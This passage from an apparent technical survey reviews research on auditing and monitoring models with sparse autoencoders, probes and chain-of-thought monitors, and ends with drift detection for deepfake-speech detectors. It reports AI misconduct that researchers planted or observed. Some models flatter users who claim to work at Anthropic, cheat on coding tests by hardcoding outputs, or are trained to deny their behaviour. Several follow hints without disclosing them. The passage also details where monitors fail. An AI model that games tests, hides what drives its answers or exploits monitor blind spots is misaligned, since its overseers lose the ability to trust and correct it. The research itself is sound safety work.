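Gadgil and colleagues tested removal on short biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using data in which the professors were men and the nurses were women, and did the same for three other pairs of professions. They then set the 20 features most associated with gender to zero and retrained the classifier. Their score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

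$$S = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

The three accuracies are those of the classifier after removal, the original biased classifier, and one trained on balanced data. If the biased classifier were 60% accurate and the balanced one 90%, a score of 0.1 would mean that removal raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

The actual scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.066, so removal recovered less than 7% of the lost accuracy in every case. The highest score came from several autoencoders trained in sequence, each on what the previous ones had not reconstructed. The language model had only about 70 million parameters, and larger models may give different results. The researchers chose the features with a probe trained on gender labels, so the experiment tests removing features rather than discovering them.

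Autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. So if the engineer finds no tag feature in one autoencoder, another might still have one.

#### Comparing with ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 text classification tasks. When both used only the last token, the autoencoder probes did better on 2.2% of the tasks. They also brought no overall benefit when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

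One of their cases did involve an unsuspected spurious feature. The task was to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people, and a single autoencoder feature did this with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the data and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. The probes were especially susceptible to this cue because they used only the last token.

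Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that an ordinary probe could have led to the same discovery, which they had first made with the autoencoder. They ran a logistic-regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. They add that the autoencoder may still have two advantages. Descriptions of many features are already available online, and an autoencoder can separate several cues that an ordinary probe combines into one direction.

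A language model writes these descriptions after reading examples that activate the feature, and they are not always right. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An engineer who read only the description would have missed what the feature detects.

### Auditing language models for hidden behaviours

With language models, the auditor may not know which behaviour to look for, let alone what triggers it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation using versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version, for instance, gives only positive feedback to users who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. This resembles reliance on a spurious feature, because the user's employer should not affect the model's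 feedback.

The researchers implanted each of the 14 behaviours by training some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They also used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It could chat with the target and use one additional tool, and it made ten guesses at the end. An audit succeeded if any guess described the behaviour. The table shows the average success rates for some of the tools.

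| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

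The three best tools use only the target's outputs. But the same three techniques were no better than plain chat when the auditor wrote the prompts itself, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. Their advantage came from the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts. The autoencoder and two other activation-reading tools used activations from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour. The comparison therefore shows that these output tools were more useful to this auditor, but not that outputs contain more information than activations.

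Tools that use activations did help with some models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of these models was sceptical about regulating AI. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. The auditor succeeded 15 times when it had the target continue raw text, again with a helper model.

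On models given the stronger training against confession, the activation tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone. No tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models to audit, which had also been trained on example conversations.

Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence but the auditor didn't understand it. One target had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable auditors may understand such evidence more often.

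They also warn that their targets may be unusually easy to audit. Training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, but a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be spread more widely across them. The main results come from a single base model.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. Its procedure, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them taken from real conversations. A language model flags unexpected behaviour, proposes possible causes, and tests them by editing the prompt and collecting new responses.

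In one case, the language model Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for the results of a short computer function called with the numbers 10 and 2. Its answer was 2 to 9, but the results went up to 11. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with these names, and in 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

The researchers used such experiments to test three tools that read activations. One, a sparse autoencoder, listed the active features, and the other two described activations in ordinary language. A predictor model read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. It could query one of the tools up to five times. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma.

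| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle (answers questions) | Natural-language autoencoder (writes descriptions) | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. Allowing more consultations did not help, and neither did a night of automated attempts to improve the prompts.

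The tools' output often mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three. The descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one conversation, Gemma had filled in the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", by copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, so the predictor, which had been right when given only the conversation, wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

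#### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

Activation-reading tools have done better in other studies where researchers planted the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves traces of the planted topic in unrelated conversations. An auditor can then look for concepts that appear in the activations but not in the prompt. In the Gemma example, the cause was in the prompt, so its presence in the activations did not look unusual.

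Similarly, the hospital tag is visible on the film, even though the knee model learned to use it from the training data. If a tool reported both "tag" and "arthritis", the engineer would still have to work out whether one led to the other.

#### What the test leaves out

The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out patching and steering because these would come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictors were supposed to predict. The result is therefore not evidence against intervening on activations. The researchers also kept only behaviours with a reasonably clear cause that a prompt edit could isolate, and the tools might be more useful for other kinds.

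An auditor who can edit the prompt has little need for such predictions, since a complete investigation costs about $2. Karvonen and colleagues see the test as a stand-in for questions that editing the prompt can't answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The tools failed on easier questions, which is a reason to be cautious about their answers to these harder ones.

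Even so, the tools might suggest causes that nobody would otherwise consider. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had apparently done so. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers described only the behaviour to two older language models, which could not have read about the cases. For every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

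Four cases are a small sample, but they suggest that when a behaviour already looks strange, testing its possible causes may be harder than thinking of them. The knee model's behaviour doesn't look strange, however. CHIVE investigates a prompt only if a language model finds something unexpected in the responses, so a correct diagnosis of arthritis would not trigger an investigation.

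## Probes against text monitors when a language model follows a hint

CHIVE has to identify what caused a response without being given a candidate cause. When researchers plant a hint in a prompt, they already know a possible cause and can check whether it mattered by running the model again without the hint. This allows a direct comparison between probes and chain-of-thought monitors, which are language models that read another model's written reasoning and judge what drove its answer.

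### A label for every question

Comparing the two runs for each question gives the hint-reliance label defined earlier, which is 1 if the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer and 0 otherwise. A monitor must predict this label from the hinted run alone, and researchers can score its predictions over thousands of questions.

Human judgments are a less clean standard. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) studied a benchmark in which people had judged whether a model's written reasoning was faithful to how it reached its answer. Of the responses judged unfaithful, 69% had wrong answers. Predicting the judgments from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, at least as high as that of any automatic metric tested. A monitor could therefore score well on these labels just by detecting wrong answers.

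Labels from paired runs can also be noisy if the model samples its words. Angdembay and colleagues collected maths problems that a model had failed without a hint and solved with one. When they ran the model again without the hint, it solved 59% of them. The models in the two main comparisons below don't sample.

### How often models leave the hint out

A chain-of-thought monitor can easily detect that a model is following a hint if the model writes that it is doing so. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how often this happens in 12 open-weight models that reason in writing before they answer. The hints always pointed to a wrong option, and in 10,276 cases the model switched to it. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not clearly acknowledge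 hints more often. The table also gives results from a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and consulted three other models when it found none.

| Supposed source of the hinted answer | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
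| A tag in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's key | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search and Sonnet disagree most on the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The phrase search counted any mention of the opinion, while Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. Models apparently mentioned the professor almost every time, but often gave other grounds for the answer. A monitor reading such a response could detect the mention but would still have to determine whether the opinion decided the answer.

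A text monitor's usefulness also depends on which text it can read. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer that users see. When a model followed a hint, the keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in its reasoning in 93.0% of cases but never in its final answers. A monitor that reads only final answers would have no such keywords to detect in about two thirds of all cases.

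Telling models to disclose hints has had mixed results. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models, which mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. This figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, so it isn't comparable with Young's. Telling the models that their reasoning was monitored made almost no difference (21.8%). Telling them to report any hints raised the rate to 100%, but in a separate test the models also reported hints in 68.2% of prompts that had none.

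Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had noticed the hints but didn't mention them. But the hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked, so a model could have first noticed it then.

Commercial models can mention hints just as rarely. On medical questions, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that wrong hints switched 72% to 82% of answers to the hinted option. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it in about half of cases.

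### Reading activations before and after the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin compared probes with a text monitor on Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They used four benchmarks covering general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a tag marking one option as correct. They made several versions of each question, each hinting at a different option, until every option was covered, so some hints named the answer the model would have given anyway.

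The text monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It received the prompt, a description of the hint, the full reasoning and the answer. It then rated from 0 to 1 how likely the monitored model was to have answered differently without the hint.

The probes used the activations at a single point, either just before the first word of the reasoning or at its end. They were of a non-linear kind called a recursive feature machine, which makes a prediction for a new activation vector *x* by comparing it with each training vector *x*′. The similarity between two vectors is

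$$K_M(x,x') = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x')^\top M\,(x-x')}\Big)$$

where *L* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and the matrix *M* sets how much each direction counts. After each round of training, the method updates *M* to give more weight to the directions in which its prediction changes fastest. Mirtaheri and Belkin ran ten rounds. These probes mostly did better than linear ones, especially before the reasoning, although linear probes suited Llama better after it.

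In the main test, the model had always given the hinted answer, and the monitor had to decide whether the model would have given that answer without the hint. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which was given all of the reasoning. Probes applied at the end did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama.

An early probe could save compute by catching reasoning that only rationalises a hint before the model generates it. But the probe runs before anyone knows whether the model will follow the hint, so it must also recognise cases where the model won't. On this task, the probes' average AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across models, benchmarks and hint types.

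For the expert and tag hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin first removed every response whose reasoning contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". This is sensible for testing whether probes can detect reliance on a hint that the text doesn't mention. But it also removes the cases that are easiest for a text monitor, which Young's results suggest can be the majority. The comparison therefore doesn't show which monitor would do better on all of a model's responses.

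#### Encoding the hint and following it

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to name the hinted option. At the end of the reasoning, these probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma in every setting, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing. They were less accurate for Llama, though still well above chance.

Probe accuracy was high even when the model rejected the hint. The models therefore encode the hint whether or not they rely on it, just as the knee model can encode the tag without using it. Such a probe also cannot distinguish a model that switched to B from one that would have chosen B anyway, because the hinted option is B in both cases. Mirtaheri and Belkin had to train separate probes to detect reliance, using labels from paired runs.

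How well a probe can recover the hint also depends on where in the reasoning it is applied. When Qwen answered general-knowledge questions that included an expert's opinion, the accuracy of a probe on one layer was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance in the middle, and rose to 0.95 near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. They did not alter the activations, so they have not shown that this late signal affects the answer.

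#### A shortcut through the correct answer

Even a probe trained to detect reliance on a hint might instead detect whether the hint is wrong. Because the model is usually right on its own, a hint that matches its own answer is usually right too, and a hint that changes its answer is more likely to be wrong. A monitor with access to the correct answers could therefore do well by flagging every wrong hint, without any information about what influenced the model.

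*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured this shortcut in a similar experiment on general-knowledge questions, where it reached an AUROC of 0.82. All the hints that changed an answer there were wrong. Mirtaheri and Belkin's hints sometimes corrected the model, so the shortcut should be weaker in their data. Both GPT-5-nano and the probes could use the shortcut, but only the probes had labelled examples to learn it from.

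### Training the text monitor too

The probes were trained on many labelled examples of the same model, benchmark and hint type, while GPT-5-nano had only written instructions. So the probes may have performed better because of their training rather than their access to activations. For instance, they could have learned which kinds of questions each model tends to get wrong.

Ferreira and colleagues address this objection by training text monitors on the same labels as the probes. They monitored only versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned to use hints. To build each text monitor, they replaced a language model's output layer with a classifier and fine-tuned it. The probes used the activations at the answer and learned how much weight to give each token and layer. Every hint was correct, so flagging wrong hints would not have detected hint use.

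The table shows the AUROC on datasets the monitors were not trained on. The text monitors in the table read only the model's ordinary output.

| Monitored model | Mathematics, text | Mathematics, probe | Question answering, text | Question answering, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in writing | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Answers directly | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| CODI (reasons in vectors) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
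| SIM-CoT (reasons in vectors) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

For the model that reasons in writing, the two monitors scored nearly the same in mathematics, but the probe scored 0.12 higher in question answering. The pattern was similar on test questions from the original datasets, where the text monitor scored about 0.92 in mathematics and 0.68 in question answering, and the probe scored about 0.91 and 0.81.

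Training the text monitor made little difference. Without that training, the language model Qwen3-14B scored 0.87 in mathematics and 0.62 in question answering, each 0.02 below the trained monitor. A lack of training therefore doesn't explain the probe's lead in question answering here, but it might explain part of the lead in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, which used other models and mostly wrong hints.

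SIM-CoT is the exception in the table. Its probe's AUROC in question answering was 0.25 lower on the new dataset than on the original, which left it close to chance. Simply flagging every answer that matches the hint scored higher, at 0.63. The cause of the drop is unclear, but the AUROC of CODI's probe also fell by 0.17, so an engineer who moves such a probe to new data needs to test it again.

The text monitor scored 0.87 in mathematics on the model that answers directly, even though that model writes no reasoning. The monitor must have learned from something other than reasoning, perhaps signs that a problem was too hard for the model. Without a hint, the model solved only about a quarter of the original problems.

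### When the reasoning contradicts the answer

Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to how visible the hint's influence is. For example, a problem might be to find how many days it takes to write 1,200 pages at 20 pages a day, with 60 given as the hint. A model that relies on the hint might write "1200/20 = 50" and then "The answer is 60". The calculation contradicts the answer, so a monitor can detect that the answer came from somewhere else.

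In mathematics, the answer contradicted the last computed step in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. For a rule that only answers yes or no, the AUROC is

$$\frac{1 + \text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{2}$$

so a monitor that did nothing but look for this contradiction would score about (1 + 0.79 − 0.04)/2 = 0.875. That is most of what the trained text monitor achieved.

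Contradictions are less common in question answering. The reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in 26% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and 7% of the others, so a rule based on this would have an AUROC of only about 0.60. A question about everyday life often has more than one answer that can be plausibly argued for. Ferreira and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the reasoning in the cases of reliance with reasoning from unrelated questions. The text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

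Mathematical reasoning doesn't always reveal reliance on a hint, however. The models in this experiment were small and wrote only equations. Angdembay and colleagues used larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which wrote full explanations. In one example, Llama failed a problem without a hint, but with one it wrote a coherent derivation of the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.

Detectors were trained to distinguish responses in which the model followed a hint from responses in which it solved the problem unaided. All the responses ended in the correct answer. The table gives the AUROC for each detector.

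| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the full response | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Probe on the question alone | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Trained text classifier | 0.611 | 0.751 |
| Simple surface features | 0.626 | 0.703 |

Here the probe clearly outperformed the text classifier in mathematics too. But the classifier was a simple one built on an older language model, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap. Every score may also partly reflect question difficulty, since the hinted responses came from problems the model had first failed.

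Probes and text monitors may also catch different cases. On the benchmark with human judgments, Angdembay and colleagues compared a probe with GPT-4o-mini, which they asked to judge the reasoning. For 144 wrong answers by Llama, the two monitors' scores were almost uncorrelated (0.05), and combining them was modestly but significantly better than using GPT-4o-mini alone. This is a small sample from one model, but it suggests that the weaker monitor may be worth keeping when both are available.

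### Turning activations into text

A probe returns a score that nobody can check by reading it. A natural language autoencoder is meant to solve this problem by describing an activation in English. It consists of two language models. The first, called the verbaliser, reads an activation vector *h* and writes a description *z*. The second, called the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. Training minimises

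$$1 - \cos\big(\mathrm{AR}(z),\, h\big)$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The loss is 0 when the rebuilt vector points in the same direction as the original.

Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions reveal that a hint caused an answer. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. In some prompts, the hint had changed the model's answer. In others, the same kind of hint named the answer the model had already given without it. The activations came from the point just before the model wrote its letter.

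Each monitor then had to choose between two accounts, one stating that the hint drove the answer and the other that the answer was the model's own. Denamganaï measured how much a description helped by repeating the test with a description of a different case. If this baseline is *F*, the gain is

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC} - F}{1 - F}$$

With a baseline of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.54, for example, the gain is 8%. The results were:

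| Result | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a linear probe, general-knowledge questions (MMLU) | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| AUROC of a linear probe, questions from the WMDP benchmark | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Descriptions that mention the hint | 0 of 465 | 0 of 630 |
| Largest gain from reading the descriptions | At most 8% | At most 8% |

The probe found information about the hint's causal role that the descriptions barely conveyed. The shortcut through correct answers can't fully explain the probe's success, because the probe still reached 0.84 on questions that Qwen got wrong without a hint, where both kinds of hint pointed to wrong options. The margin of error on that result is wide (0.67 to 0.96).

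The text descriptions of the activations covered the question, its topic and the fact that the model was about to answer. They did not even help a monitor identify the type of hint in the prompt. Two other ways of turning the activations into text did no better.

The probe again had an advantage, because it was trained on labelled examples and the monitors that read the descriptions were not. A classifier trained on the descriptions might have found indirect clues. Denamganaï also chose the position where a linear probe worked best on Qwen, and descriptions from another position might mention the hint. The models wrote no reasoning, so the experiment does not compare the descriptions with chain-of-thought monitoring.

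#### Why good reconstruction is not enough

The training rewards a description only for helping to rebuild one activation, not for ruling out a similar but false account. In another experiment on Qwen, Denamganaï found that the descriptions were good enough to identify which conversation an activation came from. But when a language model used them to tell a true account of the conversation from versions with one or two altered claims, the gain was only 12%, compared with 99.7% when it used the conversation itself.

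Denamganaï also proves that a good reconstruction score can't guarantee a readable description. Suppose the verbaliser consistently swaps the words "professor" and "metadata", and the reconstructor swaps them back. If σ is the swap and AV is the verbaliser, the pair computes

$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR}\circ\mathrm{AV}$$

The rebuilt vectors are unchanged, so the score is too, but the descriptions would mislead a reader about which hint the prompt contained.

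### What activations can add to the transcript

Whether a probe can outperform a perfect reader of the text depends on what the probe is trying to detect. Some facts are settled by the transcript, such as which hint the prompt contains. Let *Y* be such a fact, *T* the transcript, *h* an activation and *z* a description of it. Denamganaï shows that

$$I(Y;z) \le I(Y;h) \le I(Y;T) = H(Y)$$

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y*, and *I* measures how much of it each source removes. The model computes *h* from the transcript and its weights, and the weights don't depend on the conversation. So any information about *Y* in *h* must have come through the transcript, and any in *z* must have come through *h*. For these facts, activations cannot contain information that the transcript lacks.

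The text alone can't always show whether the hint caused the answer, because that also depends on the model's weights. Suppose two models receive the same question with the hint "B" and produce the same reasoning and answer, B. Without the hint, the first would still have answered B, but the second would have answered C. The hint caused only the second model's answer, so the label is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. A text monitor must give both the same score because it reads the same text, but a probe reads the models' activations, which may differ.

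The activations of two models may be the same even when only one model relies on the spurious feature. Models A and B shared every layer except the last, so no probe on the shared layers could show which of them relied on the tag. Activations can add information about reliance only if the difference between the models affects the probed layers.

For somebody who knows the weights θ, the advantage disappears in principle. If *H* stands for all the activations up to a given point in the text and *T* for the text up to that point, then

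$$I(Y;H \mid \theta) = I(Y;T \mid \theta)$$

because anyone with the weights and the transcript can compute the activations. They could also simply run the model without the hint.

Comparisons between trained and untrained text monitors need to account for what the training labels reveal. Labels from one model contain information about its weights, such as which problems it can't solve without the hint. With enough of these labels, a fine-tuned text monitor could in principle match any probe on that model, like the powerful text classifiers mentioned earlier. An untrained monitor has to estimate how the model would have behaved without the hint, and has no labels from that model to use.

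In practice, a probe can still do better because the activations make the information easier to extract. For the probe on full responses in their maths experiment, Angdembay and colleagues removed the hint, had the model reread the question and the finished response, and recorded the activations. The text classifier had access to all the text that produced these activations, yet the probe scored 0.752 on Llama's responses and the classifier scored 0.611. The model had already done processing that a simple text classifier would have had to learn.

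As in the earlier experiments on text leakage, activations should be most useful when a model relies on something it doesn't mention. An engineer who already suspects a particular hint can rerun the model without it.

A monitor is more useful when nobody knows which feature to remove, but the probes in these experiments were trained on hints that researchers had chosen. Angdembay and colleagues tested whether such probes also work on reasoning that people had judged unfaithful and that involved no planted hint. Probes trained on hinted maths problems had an average AUROC across layers of 0.616 for Llama and 0.484 for Qwen on wrong answers from the human-labelled benchmark. Probes trained on hinted logic questions transferred for Qwen but not for Llama.

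## Confidence, drift detectors and internal monitors on shifted data

Probes for reliance on hints often did worse on a new kind of question. Any monitor that runs continuously on a deployed model has the same problem, because the data keep changing after engineers tune the monitor.

*Watching the Wrong Thing* (Gavin_Lee, 2026) compares monitoring confidence with monitoring activations on AASIST and SSL-AASIST, the fake-speech detectors from the experiment on pushing activations. Both networks label about four seconds of audio as genuine or fake. Their later layers have the same design, ending in a representation of 160 numbers and a linear readout. AASIST starts with fixed sound filters, while SSL-AASIST starts with a speech encoder of about 300 million parameters, pretrained on a large body of speech. Both learned to detect fakes from the ASVspoof2019 collection. Gavin_Lee tested them on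 other clips from that collection and on clips from a newer one, ASVspoof5.

### Confidence on familiar and new recordings

Companies that use such detectors often accept or reject a clip automatically when the model is confident and send the rest to a person. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

On the familiar collection, low confidence picked out AASIST's errors with an AUROC of 0.954, while the best internal monitor reached only 0.659. Gavin_Lee had expected activations to predict errors better than confidence does. The internal monitors measured how far a clip's activations were from those typical of each class, and were not trained to predict errors. A probe trained on labelled errors might have done better, though AASIST made only about 100 errors to train it on.

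An early analysis seemed to confirm the original expectation because of a mistake in choosing test cases. Gavin_Lee scored confidence only on clips that had been successfully manipulated to fool the model. A manipulation succeeded if it pushed the model's output across the decision boundary, so the cases were selected partly on the basis of the output being tested.

Confidence became much less reliable on the new collection. AASIST rejected 702 genuine clips and accepted 64 fakes. The last column of the table uses only clips from the class with most of the errors, which was fakes for the old collection and genuine speech for the new one.

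| Model | Collection | Errors | AUROC of confidence, all clips | AUROC within one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | ASVspoof2019 | 102 | 0.947 | 0.893 |
| SSL-AASIST | ASVspoof2019 | 7 | 0.916 | 0.841 |
| AASIST | ASVspoof5 | 766 | 0.656 | 0.339 |
| SSL-AASIST | ASVspoof5 | 576 | 0.866 | 0.582 |

(Gavin_Lee gives AASIST's first figure as 0.947 here and 0.954 in the comparison with internal monitors.)

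An AUROC of 0.339 is worse than guessing, and it means AASIST tended to be more confident about the genuine clips it wrongly rejected than about those it correctly accepted. Its average confidence in the wrong rejections was 0.929, and 78.5% of them had a confidence above 0.9. A rule that sent every clip below 0.9 to a person would have missed these high-confidence errors.

### How pooling hides the problem

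The pooled figure of 0.656 looks mediocre rather than alarming because of the mix of pairs behind it. The error rates imply about 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake clips, so AASIST was right about 298 genuine clips and 936 fakes. Matching each of its 766 errors with each of its 1,234 correct answers gives about 945,000 pairs. Only 22% of these compare a rejected genuine clip with an accepted genuine clip, while 70% compare a rejected genuine clip with a rejected fake.

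In that 70%, the model called both clips fake. Confidence ranks such a pair correctly if the model was slightly less sure about the genuine clip, which is much the same as the model's original task of telling genuine speech from fake. If the pairs within the genuine class average 0.339 and the average over all pairs is 0.656, the other pairs must average about 0.75.

For SSL-AASIST, every error was a rejected genuine clip, and the same arithmetic gives about 0.99 for the pairs that compare these clips with fakes. The pooled figure is therefore useful here, because it reflects that SSL-AASIST gave almost all the fakes a lower probability of being genuine than the genuine clips it rejected. An engineer could use this difference by moving the threshold, but it would not help a rule that escalates only clips near the old threshold.

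### The same failure, with different repairs

Both models rejected more than half of the genuine speech in the new collection. Gavin_Lee tried two simple repairs: moving the threshold and refitting only the readout. Each repair was fitted on some labelled clips from the new collection, and its error rate was measured on others.

| Repair | AASIST's error rate | SSL-AASIST's error rate |
|---|---|---|
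| None | 37.4% | 28.7% |
| Move the threshold | 28.9% | 4.2% |
| Refit the readout | 23.0% | 3.0% |

SSL-AASIST's main problem was a misplaced threshold. On the new recordings, the probability it assigned to "genuine" fell towards zero for both classes, but its scores still separated them. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.0003 removed 85% of its errors.

Gavin_Lee trained linear probes on the 160 numbers that the readout receives in AASIST and in SSL-AASIST. On familiar recordings, the probes separated genuine from fake speech almost perfectly in both models. On new recordings, the probes' AUROC was 0.996 for SSL-AASIST but 0.859 for AASIST, which suggests that AASIST's earlier layers had lost some of the information. AASIST's readout also made poor use of what remained, since the model's own output had an AUROC of only 0.776.

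Gavin_Lee concludes that this diagnosis required examining the models' internal representations, because a benchmark would have shown only that both models got worse. That seems too strong for SSL-AASIST, since anyone with its outputs and some labels could have found the fault by trying a new threshold. The probe was more useful for AASIST, where it showed that refitting the readout was worthwhile but unlikely to be enough.

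The choice of layer mattered too. A probe on an earlier layer of AASIST reached 0.881 and suggested that simple repairs could remove 48% of the errors. But refitting the readout, which doesn't receive that layer's activations directly, removed only 39%.

Some of the diagnosis remains uncertain. The probes were linear, so they may have missed some information, and Gavin_Lee did not test whether retraining AASIST's earlier layers would remove the remaining errors. SSL-AASIST may also have had an advantage, because its speech encoder was trained partly on recordings from the same source as the genuine clips in ASVspoof5.

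Neither the probe nor the repairs identify the sounds a detector relies on. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) studied three detectors that performed similarly on ASVspoof5, including a version of AASIST with a different speech encoder. The detectors relied on different cues, including the non-speech parts of a recording and small flaws in individual speech sounds. The researchers confirmed this by masking parts of the input, which is an intervention rather than passive monitoring.

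### Testing whether the data have changed

The monitors described so far score one input at a time. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) contrasts these scores with tests that compare a window of recent inputs to reference data. A window test can detect a change even when no single input looks unusual.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an early comparison of window tests for images. An image has too many pixels for most statistical tests to work well, so they first reduced each image to fewer numbers. They then compared old and new images on each number with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. They tried this on handwritten digits and small photographs, with changes such as adding noise, rotating the images, and removing some or all of one class. The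 table gives the share of these changes that each method detected.

| What the test compares | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components (main directions of variation) | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Trained autoencoder's compressed version | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Untrained autoencoder's compressed version | 33% | 56% | 77% |
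| Classifier's probabilities for each label | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's chosen labels | 22% | 46% | 57% |

The classifier's probabilities worked best at every sample size. Its predicted labels did much worse, because a label stays the same when only the classifier's confidence changes. Rabanser and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to tell old images from new ones. It detected 21% of the changes with 100 images and 67% with 10,000.

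This result favours outputs over several other summaries of an image, but the comparison did not include the classifier's hidden layers. Later researchers have run shift tests on both outputs and hidden layers. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) focuses on tests of outputs and of features, because neither requires training a new model for each batch. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, applies the same statistical test to a model's probabilities and to the activations just before its final stage. It notes that the activations can respond to changes that may not affect the labels.

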